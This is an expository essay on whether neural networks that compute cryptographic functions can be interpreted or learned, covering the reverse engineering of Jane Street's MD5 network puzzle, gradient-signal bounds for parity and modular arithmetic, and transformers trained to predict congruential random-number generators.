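The solver whose work the firm describes was a university student called Alex. He noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, which training would hardly ever produce, and concluded that somebody had designed the network for a specific computation. He then worked out that the last two layers check whether sixteen numbers from the layers before them match sixteen stored targets. Each number is a byte, from 0 to 255. For a byte v and a target x, the network computes

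ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

The second-to-last layer has 48 units, which compute these three terms for each of the sixteen bytes, with the targets stored in the biases. The last layer applies the weights 1, −2 and 1.

According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a later write-up, the first target is 199. If v is also 199, the terms give 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is 200, they give 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and if v is 210, they give 10 − 22 + 12 = 0. For any v below 199, all three terms are 0. So the expression is 1 for a match and 0 for every other whole number. The last layer adds the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all sixteen bytes match.

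This design also blocks a common way to find an input that produces a particular output, which is to start from an arbitrary input and use the gradient to see which small changes bring the output closer to the goal. The expression is flat on both sides of the target. Changing the byte from 210 to 209 leaves the expression at 0, so the gradient doesn't show that this is the right direction.

### From two million nodes to twenty thousand variables

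Alex now knew what the earlier layers had to produce, but not how they produced it. He spent hours tracing connections by hand but found no parts he could understand. He then tried to solve the whole network by computer as a set of equations. ReLU units complicate this because each can be on or off, so he gave every unit an extra variable to record its state. The solver ran without finishing.

He therefore looked for ways to shrink the problem without changing the answer. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the nodes only copied a value from the layer before, because in a plain stack of layers a value needed later has to pass through every layer in between. He merged these copies. He also merged units with identical inputs and removed ReLUs that could never receive a negative number. Along the way, he noticed that the same few kinds of node kept appearing. These reductions cut the problem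 from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

Next, he worked forwards through the layers to find the largest value each node could take. Many were limited to 0 or 1, which let him switch to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. This version of the problem had 200,000 variables. The solver reduced these to 20,000 after a day, then made no further progress.

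We now know that Alex's solver had no realistic chance. Zaikin (2024), in *Inverting Step-Reduced SHA-1 and MD5 by Parameterized SAT Solvers*, reports that SAT solvers had inverted versions of MD5 cut down to 28 steps by 2012, and that nobody had got any further since. He inverted 29 of the full function's 64 steps by constructing 31 problems of intermediate difficulty between one step and the next and tuning a solver on the easiest. Zaikin also knew which function he was attacking, while Alex's solver had only a large set of unlabelled conditions.

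The reductions made the network a hundred times smaller in one sense, but they removed mostly wiring. The hash function itself remained, and none of the simplifications gave any sign that it was a hash function.

### How Alex identified the hash

Alex made progress by reasoning that a person had designed the network to be interesting to solve, so it probably contained a function that search could not reverse. Hash functions were the obvious candidates. He plotted the layer widths and saw a repeating pattern, which Jane Street describes as 32 periods of length 48. He asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and learned that nearly all of them do.

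That answer doesn't match MD5's specification. Rivest (1992), in *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, defines four rounds of sixteen steps, which makes 64, as in SHA-256. The general design is also the same, but MD5 has a state of four words, A to D, and a 128-bit output. A typical step is

new A = B + rotate(A + F(B, C, D) + word of the message + constant),

where F combines three words bit by bit and changes from round to round.

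Perhaps each of the 32 periods covered two steps. The total of 2,721 layers fits this if each period was really 84 layers long and somebody swapped the digits to get 48. Thirty-two periods of 84 layers make 2,688, which leaves 33 layers for preparing the input and checking the result, whereas 32 periods of 48 layers make only 1,536. With 84 layers per period, each step would take 42. That is plausible, because Jane Street says its adder takes about twenty layers, and each step needs one round of addition before the rotation and another after it. This is only a guess from arithmetic, and it doesn't explain why the pattern didn't repeat after every step.

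Identifying the hash function didn't depend on the number of blocks. Alex fed strings into the network, computed several common hashes of the same strings with ordinary programs, and compared the results with the sixteen bytes that reached the second-to-last layer. Only MD5 matched. Two unrelated 128-bit outputs agree by chance about once in 2^128 tries, so even one match is overwhelming evidence that the network computes MD5 on that string.

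So Alex identified the function from its behaviour, after a guess based on the designer's likely intentions and a visible pattern in the architecture. If the designer had invented a new hash function, Alex would have had nothing to compare the outputs with. The weights did contain enough information to identify MD5 directly, since its 64 published constants must be in the network in some form. But he would have had to suspect a hash function before looking for them.

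### Matching the neurons to the algorithm

Alex realised that matching outputs didn't prove that the network always computes MD5. The hashes were wrong once the input reached around 32 characters. He spent two days tracking down the fault, hoping it might help him reverse the function.

This was the first time he could read the mechanism. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote him an ordinary MD5 program. He recorded each variable's values as the program ran and searched each block of the network for neurons with the same values. Some groups of neurons matched MD5's variables exactly, and others held values from partway through a calculation. He could then follow a long input through the network until the network's values differed from the program's.

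The fault was in the first seven layers. MD5 adds the message's length in bits to the end of the message, split into bytes with the least significant byte first. A message of 48 characters has 384 bits, which is 128 + 1 × 256, so the first four bytes should be 128, 1, 0 and 0. The network produced 384, 0, 0 and 0. When later layers converted the 384 to eight bits, the lowest bit came out as 130 and the other seven as 1.

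The gates described above work only on 0s and 1s. Given 130 and 1, the formula for AND returns 130 + 1 − 1 = 130, and values like this passed through the rest of the network. Alex wrote a modified version of MD5 that behaved the same way, but it seemed just as hard to reverse. When he reported this, Jane Street told him the bug was an accident.

The designers had meant solvers to guess the input once they knew the hash. Hints in the puzzle suggested that the input was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried pairs of the 10,000 most common words, and a longer list now gave him the answer. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports it as "bitter lesson", the title of an essay on AI by Rich Sutton.

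### What an explanation of the network allows

By the end, Alex had a decomposition in the engineering sense. He could say which neurons held which variable and how each variable followed from earlier ones, precisely enough to find a bug that the network's designers had missed and that tests on short strings would never have revealed. The network was now as readable as MD5 itself, but a word of the state halfway through still had no simple description in terms of the message, for the same reason as in SHA-256.

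A complete explanation of the network also didn't let Alex work backwards from the hash. Rivest conjectured that finding a message with a given MD5 hash takes about 2^128 operations. Zaikin confirms in *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* that inverting MD5 is still unrealistic, although collisions, which are pairs of messages with the same hash, are now easy to find. Alex succeeded because 10,000 words make only 100 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Even a list ten times as long makes only 10 billion. If the author had chosen 31 random characters, Alex could not have found them even if he had understood every neuron.

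Many inputs almost certainly pass the test, although the write-up claims that "bitter lesson" is the only one. The network computes MD5 correctly for inputs of up to 31 characters, and there are about 2^248 of these if any byte is allowed. About one in 2^128 of them should have the right hash, which leaves roughly 2^120. ARC would probably count this estimate as a success, since it follows from the structure of the network and no amount of sampling could have produced it. It would be much less satisfying to someone who wanted an example of a dangerous input.

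The puzzle was also easier in some ways than a trained network would have been. Whole-number weights let Alex merge nodes safely, every bit had its own neuron, and the blocks repeated. Bates, whose constructed networks are equally tidy, warns that this readability doesn't carry over to trained ones, where the neurons may be reordered, rescaled and entangled. He stresses the enormous number of possible orderings, but reordering alone would not have stopped Alex, because he searched for neurons by their values. Entanglement would have been a bigger obstacle, since a variable spread over many neurons might not match any single one.

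### Inputs that are not bits

A network built from gates agrees with the original function on 0s and 1s, but it also accepts every other number, and it may be much easier to attack with those inputs. The value of 130 in the faulty network is an example of this.

Shamir illustrates this with a network that outputs 1 for a single secret string of bits. For the string 1, 0, 1 it computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

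Someone who can't see the weights and can input only bits has to try up to eight inputs to find the string, or up to 2^n for a string of n bits. If other numbers are allowed, three tries are enough. The input 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 gives 2.5, and a positive output means the first bit is 1. The input 0.5, 3.5, 0.5 gives 0, so the second bit is 0. The input 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 gives 2.5 again, so the third bit is 1.

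Shamir and his colleagues built AES, a standard cipher, as a ReLU network and attacked it with related methods. By moving the inputs slightly away from 0 and 1 and checking whether the output changed, they recovered the whole 128-bit key in negligible time. They then designed a protected version with a proof of security. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, have since attacked the protected version using floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use. It remains open whether any security guarantee holds under floating-point arithmetic.

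These attacks recover a secret key, and MD5 has no key, so they don't give a way to invert the puzzle network. But they do show that a network with no shortcuts on the inputs it was designed for can still have them on other inputs.

### Networks designed as hash functions

The MD5 network copies an existing hash function. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a very simple network could itself be a hash function. To be one, it must have fewer output bits than input bits and be collision-resistant, which means that no efficient method can find two inputs with the same output.

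Their network has a single layer. It takes N inputs, each 1 or −1, multiplies them by a table of random numbers to get P sums, and turns each sum into 1 or −1. An ordinary network of this kind would just report whether each sum is positive. Benedetti and colleagues use a square wave, which keeps switching between 1 and −1 as the sum grows. If it switches every 0.5, sums of 0.3 and 1.3 give 1 and a sum of 0.7 gives −1. Small changes to the input can then flip many outputs. (They describe the N inputs as the network's weights and the random table as its data, so that a collision is a pair of networks that label all the data alike. The mathematics is the same either way.)

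Inputs that differ in only a few places can still collide. To prevent this, Benedetti and colleagues first pass the input through an error-correcting code, which turns different inputs into strings that differ in many places.

Their evidence that the remaining collisions are hard to find is a property called an overlap gap. For suitable settings, there are huge numbers of collisions, but any group of several contains two that are either very similar or very different. Mathematicians have proved that *stable* algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the random table changes slightly, fail when there is such a gap. As the table gradually changed, a stable algorithm's answers would have to pass through the intermediate degrees of similarity that the gap rules out.

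They also tried to find collisions with one of the better methods for such problems, on networks with up to 32,000 inputs. In the case they tested, it worked only while the number of outputs was below about 15% of the number of inputs. The theory had predicted trouble from about 90%, where the gap appears, so the problem seems to become hard for this method well before that point.

None of this proves collision resistance. An algorithm that isn't stable might still find collisions, and some problems with linear structure have similar gaps even though ordinary equation-solving handles them easily. Calculating where the gap begins also requires assuming a symmetry that Benedetti and colleagues could confirm only in special cases. They call their network a candidate, and cryptographers have had far less time to attack it than MD5 or SHA-256.

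If the candidate proves secure, a hash function doesn't need dozens of repeated steps. Apart from the error-correcting code, each output bit comes from one weighted sum and the square wave, so there is hardly any intermediate computation to decompose. A person could describe the whole mechanism in two sentences and still be unable to find two inputs with the same output.

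## Whether gradient descent can find such functions: the theory

Jane Street's designers chose every weight of the MD5 network. Training would instead have to find such a function from examples, by adjusting the weights a little at a time. There are good theoretical reasons to think that it usually can't. One comes from cryptography and applies to every efficient learning method. Another comes from the mathematics of gradients and also applies to some functions that are easy to explain.

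### Learning a pseudorandom function would break it

In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published the paper that founded the mathematical theory of efficient learning, and he already saw that pseudorandom functions must be hard to learn (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). These functions come in families, with one function for each key, so a family with 128-bit keys has 2^128 members. Each member has a small Boolean circuit, but no efficient test can tell a randomly chosen member from a truly random function, even if the test can choose the inputs.

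Now suppose that some training method could learn any member of the family from examples and then predict its one-bit output on 90% of new inputs. Anybody could turn that method into a test:

1. Take an unknown function, which is either a random member of the family or truly random, and collect examples of its inputs and outputs.
2. Run the training method on the examples to get a predictor.
3. Compare the predictor with the function on 1,000 new inputs.
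4. Answer "pseudorandom" if the predictor gets more than 600 right, and "random" otherwise.

The predictor gets about 900 right if the function belongs to the family. If the function is truly random, its outputs on new inputs are independent of the examples, so the predictor gets about 500 right and almost never more than 600. The test would therefore nearly always give the correct answer, which contradicts the definition. So no efficient training method can learn the family. Such a method can't reach even 51% accuracy, because 100,000 new inputs would be enough to distinguish that from 50%.

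The argument covers every architecture and every training method that finishes in a feasible time, because it doesn't rely on any details of neural networks. It still holds if the learner chooses its own examples.

Some 140 one-bit answers are almost certainly enough to identify the right key, because each one rules out about half of the remaining keys. Somebody with unlimited time could then find the key by trying them all, so a shortage of data is not the obstacle. Pure memorisation is different, because even unlimited time would not help with unseen examples.

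The result rests on the unproved assumption that pseudorandom functions exist. They exist if one-way functions do, and most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. Servedio explains that some such assumption is unavoidable, because if P equalled NP, an efficient method could learn every function with a small Boolean circuit.

A network does not need to be deep to compute the hard functions. Naor and Reingold showed that five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring certain products of two primes is hard. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1, so it is a simple kind of neuron.

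Kearns and Valiant reached similar conclusions from public-key encryption, in which everyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret can decrypt it. A toy version multiplies the primes 5 and 11 to get 55 and encrypts a number by cubing it modulo 55. This turns 2 into 8, 3 into 27, 4 into 9 and 7 into 13. To decrypt, one raises the result to the 27th power modulo 55, and finding the exponent 27 requires the two primes. (They are easy to find here, but not when each has hundreds of digits.)

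An eavesdropper can encrypt as many numbers as she likes, then swap each input with its output to get a correct example of decryption, such as 8 going to 2 or 27 going to 3. If a network could learn from these examples to decrypt new messages, the encryption would not be secure.

Kearns and Valiant then made the function much simpler without making it easier to learn. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the 27th power of y is y¹⁶ × y⁸ × y² × y. They put the list y, y², y⁴, y⁸, y¹⁶ into the input, so the function only has to multiply the right entries. The list can't help a learner, who could have calculated it from y anyway. But it removes most of the function's computation, and the rest fits in a shallow Boolean circuit. A learner can therefore have many correct intermediate values and still fail, if none of them depends on the secret.

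### A single public function has no secret

MD5 and SHA-256 have no key, and the argument says nothing about a single known function. As Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out, an "algorithm" that simply returns a particular function learns it trivially. Someone could start training with the weights of the MD5 network, for example, and the network would compute MD5 before it had seen any examples. (The second author is Ohad Shamir, not the cryptographer who built AES as a network.)

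A theorem about one fixed function must therefore specify the network and its starting weights. Nobody has proved such a theorem for SHA-256. It is still reasonable to expect gradient descent to fail, because a network with random starting weights contains no information about the function's constants or its sequence of steps, so the constants might as well be a secret key. A language model may have been trained on the published standard and could write a program from it, but it would then be learning from a description rather than from inputs and outputs.

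These theorems also concern the hardest functions a network could represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a version for networks with only two layers of threshold gates. Without assumptions about the data, even this small class includes cryptographically hard prediction problems, but the paper notes that this doesn't imply that practical networks are unlearnable.

### How much a gradient reveals

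At each step, gradient descent adjusts the weights using the gradient, which is how fast the error changes with each weight. If the gradient is nearly the same whichever function produced the examples, it can't steer the network towards the right one.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured this by how much the gradient varies across a set of possible targets. Suppose there are m targets with outputs of 1 or −1, and any two of them are orthogonal, which here means that they agree on exactly half of the inputs. Let G² be the average squared length of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. Then, at any setting of the weights,

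variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/m.

The proof is short for the squared error. On an input x, the error is ½(p(x) − h(x))², where p(x) is the network's output and h(x) is the target. Its derivative with respect to one weight is (p(x) − h(x)) × g(x), where g(x) is the derivative of p(x) with respect to that weight. The target appears only in the product h(x) × g(x), so the average gradient depends on h only through the average of this product, which is the correlation between h and g.

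We can picture g as an arrow and the m orthogonal targets as perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the arrow's components in those directions add up to at most its squared length. The average square is therefore at most the squared length divided by m, and summing this bound over all the weights gives G²/m.

Parity is the standard example. The target is the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits, and the network has to learn from examples which bits are in the subset. The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are orthogonal. If the hidden subset has 100 bits, the parity of any 99 of them predicts the target no better than chance.

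The square root of the variance is the typical size of the useful signal. Averaging the gradient over N random examples leaves an error of roughly G/√N, so it takes about m examples for the error to shrink to the size of the signal.

| Hidden target | Possible targets (m) | Signal, at most | Examples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of any subset of 100 bits | 2^100, or 1.3 × 10^30 | 9 × 10^(−16) of G | 10^30 |
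| Parity of 3 bits out of 100 | 161,700 | 1/402 of G | 160,000 |

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers at about one part in ten million, so it would lose the signal in the first row altogether. A small computer can handle the case in the second row. The two functions can be described equally clearly, and a network can easily represent either.

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on parities of random subsets of the input bits. The networks had enough neurons to represent any parity, but with about 30 input bits they did no better than chance in a reasonable time. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network would not make the average gradient more informative.

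Yet parity is easy for a different algorithm. Take three bits and write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for whether each one counts. Suppose the input 110 has parity 1, 011 has parity 1 and 111 has parity 0. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, this means

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the first and third bits count. For 100 bits, slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly. This method, Gaussian elimination, uses each example as an exact equation, whereas the average gradient mixes the examples and the information nearly cancels out.

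The bound concerns a target chosen at random from many, so it doesn't explain why networks in practice also fail to learn the parity of all the input bits, which is a single, known function. Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that this failure occurs in a standard network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random starting weights and a little random noise at each training step. For a parity of k bits, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with k, although a network with k + 1 neurons can represent the function exactly.

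The proof shows that for nearly all weights, the gradient is exponentially small. It is much larger near some special weights, but training has no guidance until it gets there. The result is asymptotic, however. With noise of size 1 and a million steps, the theorem applies only to parities of more than two thousand bits, while real networks fail on much shorter ones.

### Multiplying by a hidden number

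There is a similar result for modular multiplication, which is closer to cryptography. *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) studies the function that takes x to ax modulo a prime p, where a is a hidden number. In the task Nguyen studied, the network received both x and a, and p was small.

The hidden number is easy to find by algebra from a single example, if one can see the complete answer. Suppose p = 13 and the function takes 5 to 7, so 5a equals 7 modulo 13. Since 5 × 8 = 40, which is 1 modulo 13, multiplying both sides by 8 shows that a equals 56 modulo 13, which is 4.

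The functions with different values of a are nearly orthogonal. Takhanov and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient falls at least as fast as 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors, and their measurements at random starting weights suggested a rate closer to 1/p. They also trained networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer to predict the last bit of the answer, and the networks succeeded less often as p grew.

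The theorem doesn't fully explain those failures. It implies only that training needs many more than about p^(1/6) steps. For a 40-bit prime, p^(1/6) is around 100, and training in these experiments ran for about 70,000 steps. For a 2,048-bit prime, a size that cryptographers use, it is more than 10^100, which is out of reach.

The shape of the error function is part of the difficulty. *Machine learning for modular multiplication*, a 2024 paper on recovering such a hidden multiplier, found that the gradient oscillates, with the largest swings close to the right answer.

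Gradient descent works best when the gradient shrinks near the answer, so that the steps get smaller as the guess improves. The researchers therefore replaced the gradient with its reciprocal.

*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to families of functions in which a randomly chosen function's value at one input reveals almost nothing about its value at another. These include functions from lattice cryptography.

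### Training that gets past the barrier

The bound applies to gradients averaged over very many examples. In practice, networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. In 2020 Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning*, proved that suitably built networks trained this way can in principle learn anything, including parity, that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

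The method is to design the network and its starting weights so that training runs another algorithm. A gradient from a single example contains information about that example, so each step can store that information in the weights. The network can then run Gaussian elimination on the stored information. This works even if the gradients are slightly noisy, but fails if each gradient averages over a large enough batch.

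Nobody trains networks like this, but the theorem rules out any claim that gradient descent can never learn parity, whatever the network. It does not affect the cryptographic argument, because these networks work by imitating an efficient learning algorithm, and none exists for a pseudorandom function with an unknown key.

Ordinary networks can learn parity if only a few of the input bits affect the answer. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with up to 30 input bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. Many kinds of network learned the task within 100,000 steps. For k relevant bits out of n, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that depends on k. This is close to the theoretical minimum for methods that rely on averages.

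The error stayed flat for most of the training and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights had been improving all along, though this didn't show in the error. If the network had been searching at random, some of their million runs would have succeeded early, but none did.

For example, suppose there are five inputs, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two, which is their parity in this notation. A single ReLU unit starts with a weight of 1 on every input and is trained to increase the correlation between its output and the target. Averaged over all 32 input combinations, the first gradient step raises the weights on the first two inputs by 3/16 of the step size and lowers the other three by 1/16. The unit still predicts parity badly, but it now gives more weight to the two inputs that determine the target.

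The distribution of the inputs can also make a function easier to learn. In the calculations above, every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each of 100 bits is 1 only 1% of the time, then about 37% of the inputs contain exactly one 1, and the answer for such an input shows whether that bit counts. This doesn't help with a pseudorandom function, which is hard to learn even when the learner can choose every input.

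Another route is a target that rewards partial knowledge. With inputs of 1 and −1, the product x₁x₂x₃…x₁₀₀ is the parity of all 100 bits, and no smaller product correlates with it. A *staircase function* adds the smaller products to the target:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂x₃…x₁₀₀.

A learner that doesn't know the order of the bits can first test each of the 100 bits and find that only x₁ correlates with the target. It can then test x₁ multiplied by each of the remaining 99, and so on. The whole search takes 5,050 tests, even though the target's last term is a parity that, on its own, would have to be picked out from 2^100 candidates. The search only idealises training, because a network has to form these products by adjusting weights. But it shows why a complicated function can be easier to learn than one of its parts.

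*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proved that for some kinds of data, training one layer at a time can learn functions that shallow networks can't represent efficiently. But Barak and colleagues later gave an example where training each layer separately can't succeed and training them together does.

### Teaching the intermediate steps

Training can also supply the correct intermediate values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small pictures, each with one straight line, and trained it to determine whether the number of lines sloping in a particular direction was odd or even. When they trained it only on the final answer, learning became much slower as they added pictures, until the network made no progress. A network also trained on the correct slope for each picture learned far faster.

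When a function is the parity of a hidden subset of bits, intermediate values can reveal the whole subset. Suppose only the first and third of four bits count, and a trace records the running parity after each bit. For the input 1111, the trace is 1, 1, 0, 0. The parity starts at 0 and changes at the first and third positions, so this one trace identifies the subset.

Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, study the extreme case of this, in which a single neuron is used repeatedly. It reads the input, computes a number and appends it to the input, then reads the longer input and computes the next number, much as a language model writes one token after another. They prove that such a neuron can carry out any computation that has a reasonably small Boolean circuit, and that an efficient algorithm can learn its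 weights from complete traces.

The neuron applies the same list of weights at every step, so the weight on an earlier number depends only on how many steps ago it appeared. If the values of four gates appeared at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, the connections from the first gate to the second and from the second to the third would have to share a weight. Placing the values at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 avoids this, because the six gaps between them are all different. Such positions exist for any number of gates, and they grow only in proportion to the square of that number.

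Learning then becomes easy because a trace breaks the computation into many separate examples for the same neuron. In a test on photographs, Magen and colleagues trained a neuron on 4,000 traces from an ordinary image network, without access to the network's weights. The neuron was right 72.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as the network, and the two agreed on 99.5% of the photographs. The neuron needs about as many weights as the original computation has connections, so this method doesn't compress the network.

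They also prove that learning from final answers alone is infeasible if one-way functions exist. So a pseudorandom function with an unknown key cannot feasibly be learned from its outputs, but it can be learned from complete traces of its Boolean circuit. The traces contain values that depend on the key, unlike the list of powers that Kearns and Valiant added to the input. Training a network on traces of SHA-256 would produce a learned hash function, but the training data would already contain its intermediate values.

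### Does learnable mean interpretable?

These results suggest a reason for optimism about interpretability. Standard training seems to work only when it can reach the answer through small changes to the weights that each help a little. If so, the finished network should consist of pieces that were each simple enough to find and useful enough to keep, and researchers might explain it by retracing how training added them. A hash function doesn't allow this gradual improvement. Someone who has every step of SHA-256 right except the first predicts its output no better than someone who has none right.

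However, being learnable and having readable steps are different properties, and all four combinations occur:

| | Standard training can learn it | Standard training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Readable intermediate values | Modular addition with a small n; parity of a few bits | Parity of a large hidden subset |
| No useful intermediate values known | A table of random labels | A pseudorandom function with an unknown key |

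The parity of a large subset of bits splits into readable XOR gates, but knowing the parity of some of the relevant bits doesn't help to predict the parity of all of them. Gradient descent relies on pieces that reduce the error during training, and these need not be the pieces that make sense to a reader. The optimistic argument is only that learned functions have readable pieces, so a function that has readable pieces but can't be learned doesn't refute it.

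Memorisation is a direct counterexample. Suppose a network must store random labels for 1,500 examples. The same calculation as before gives a variance of exactly G²/1,500 across all possible tables of labels, so the signal is about 1/39 of G. This signal is much stronger than the one for the parity of three bits out of 100. Training can build a lookup table in small steps, improving the answer for one example after another, and each improvement reduces the error.

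A defender could limit the argument to networks that generalise. Such a network has found some regularity in the data, and learning it may have produced interpretable parts. Modular addition and the parity of a few bits support this, but researchers knew the solutions in advance. ARC's 432-weight network is less encouraging because its task is easy to describe, yet most of its neurons still have no clear role.

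The general theorems don't show that learnable functions are interpretable either. Abbe and Sandon's networks can learn whatever any efficient algorithm can learn, and such an algorithm need not produce a readable result. Any argument that learnability implies interpretability therefore has to use specific properties of ordinary networks and natural data, and nobody has yet proved a version that does.

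It is also unclear how much of what language models learn resembles a large parity. Their training data contain explanations and worked solutions as well as answers, and learning easier tasks may help them learn harder ones. A model might therefore learn something it could not have learned from final answers alone. The method it learns might be longer than necessary, because gradient descent could reach only that method through gradual improvements.

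Finally, the impossibility results all concern a network that has to match a function someone else chose. They don't rule out a network learning its own way to scramble its inputs when any scrambling will do. Training apparently increased the scrambling of athletes' names in Pythia, which didn't require discovering a secret key. There is no obvious reason for training to make such scrambling as thorough as a cryptographic hash, since later layers only need to distinguish the names, but even much weaker scrambling could make the intermediate values hard to read.

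## What happened when networks were trained on ciphers, hashes and pseudorandom numbers

In theory, no efficient training method can learn a secure function from its outputs, but many insecure functions also produce random-looking output. Researchers have trained networks on some of these, from simple number generators to shortened versions of real hash functions and ciphers. The results show how much scrambling ordinary training can overcome, and a few studies also examined what the trained networks compute.

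### Predicting a simple number generator

A *linear congruential generator* produces random-looking numbers by multiplying the last number by a, adding c, and keeping the remainder after division by a modulus m:

new x = (a × old x + c) modulo m.

With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a starting value of 1, the next number is 5 × 1 + 3 = 8. The next calculation gives 5 × 8 + 3 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 16. The sequence visits every number from 0 to 15 once before it returns to 1. The order looks haphazard until the numbers are written in binary.

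| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Binary | 0001 | 1000 | 1011 | 1010 | 0101 | 1100 | 1111 | 1110 | 1001 |

The last bit alternates between 1 and 0. The last two bits repeat every four steps and the last three repeat every eight, so anyone who can look back eight steps can copy three of the four bits. Taking every fourth number also gives a simpler sequence (1, 5, 9, 13), in which each number is 4 more than the one before. The same thing happens for larger powers of 2, with longer skips.

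These generators are not cryptographically secure. In this example, someone who knows m can recover the rule from the three numbers 1, 8 and 11. The differences between them are 7 and 3. Each difference is a times the previous one, modulo 16, so 7a equals 3 modulo 16. Multiplying both sides by 7 gives a = 5, since 49 is 1 modulo 16 and 21 is 5. Then c is 3, because 5 × 1 + c must equal 8 modulo 16.

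*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to predict the next number in sequences where each number x is followed by (ax + c) mod m. For m = 2,048, it used 100,000 training sequences with many values of a and c, and tested the network on values left out of training, so the network had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers in each sequence. A transformer with one layer and one attention head could do this.

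The network received each of the 2,048 numbers as a separate symbol, with no information about its digits. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, was then applied to the network's representations of the numbers. The main direction separated odd numbers from even ones. The next two grouped the numbers by their remainder after division by 4, and later ones did the same for higher powers of 2. The network had therefore learned to represent the numbers by their binary digits, with the first directions corresponding to the last digits.

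The attention head used these digits by looking back mainly by the largest power of 2 available. To predict the number at position 100, it looked most strongly 64 places back, then 32. The network's accuracy rose in steps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as each longer skip became available. When the researchers blocked every position except the one with the most attention, the network could still copy the low bits but could no longer predict the high ones. Unblocking the second most attended position improved the copying but hardly helped with the high bits, which depended on weaker connections to other positions. Neurons in the next part of the layer each responded to the correct answer in a periodic pattern, and these patterns reinforced each other only at that answer, as the waves do in modular addition.

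This is a decomposition with readable intermediate values, and the blocking experiments support it. But the network did not learn the three-number method, and it needs many more numbers to predict reliably. That fits the idea that training favours methods that can be learned gradually, because each extra bit a network copies correctly improves its predictions a little.

### Larger and unknown moduli

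The task is harder when the modulus also changes from one sequence to the next, and networks then needed at least three layers. In a four-layer network, different attention heads grouped numbers by their remainders after division by different numbers. For the modulus 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², disabling a head that grouped numbers by their remainder after division by 14 left the network unable to predict the parts of the answer that depend on 7. Its predictions of the parts that depend on 2 and 3 got worse but stayed above chance.

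Another head attended to the largest numbers so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus m. When Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output on a sequence with modulus 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024. They found no other head with this effect, but could not work out in detail how this network computes the higher digits.

When the modulus m was known, the method scaled up to m = 2³². Training a two-layer network on about a million sequences took nearly 22 hours on four graphics processors, and only one of five runs reached 100% accuracy and stayed there. The successful network can't have stored the sequences, because 2⁶¹ pairs of a and c make such a generator run through all 2³² numbers. The number of earlier values needed for perfect prediction grew roughly as the fourth root of m.

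Two design choices made the structure easier to find. For large moduli, the researchers split each number into bytes, so the network did not have to discover the low-order digits entirely by itself. In the experiments with changing moduli, splitting numbers in base 243, a power of 3, gave better results for moduli that are powers of 3. The tests also included only generators that visit all m numbers before repeating. If m is prime, this requires a = 1, so the generator just adds the same number each time. The tests therefore avoided multiplication by a hidden number modulo a large prime, a harder problem on which Takhanov and colleagues' networks failed.

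### Generators that scramble their output

*Permuted congruential generators* hide the weak low bits by scrambling each number before releasing it. They update a hidden state with the same recurrence and output a scrambled part of it. In one version with a 16-bit state, the generator XORs the two halves of the state and rotates the resulting byte by the number in the state's top three bits. For example, if the state is 10110010 01101001, the XOR of its halves is 11011011. The top three bits of the state are 101, or 5, so the generator rotates the byte five places to the right and outputs 11011110.

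These generators pass demanding statistical tests, and NumPy, a widely used numerical computing library, uses one with a 128-bit state by default. They are not cryptographically secure either. In 2020 Bouillaguet and colleagues published an attack that recovers the state of a 128-bit version from 64 outputs in at most about 20,000 hours of processor time, if the attacker knows the multiplier.

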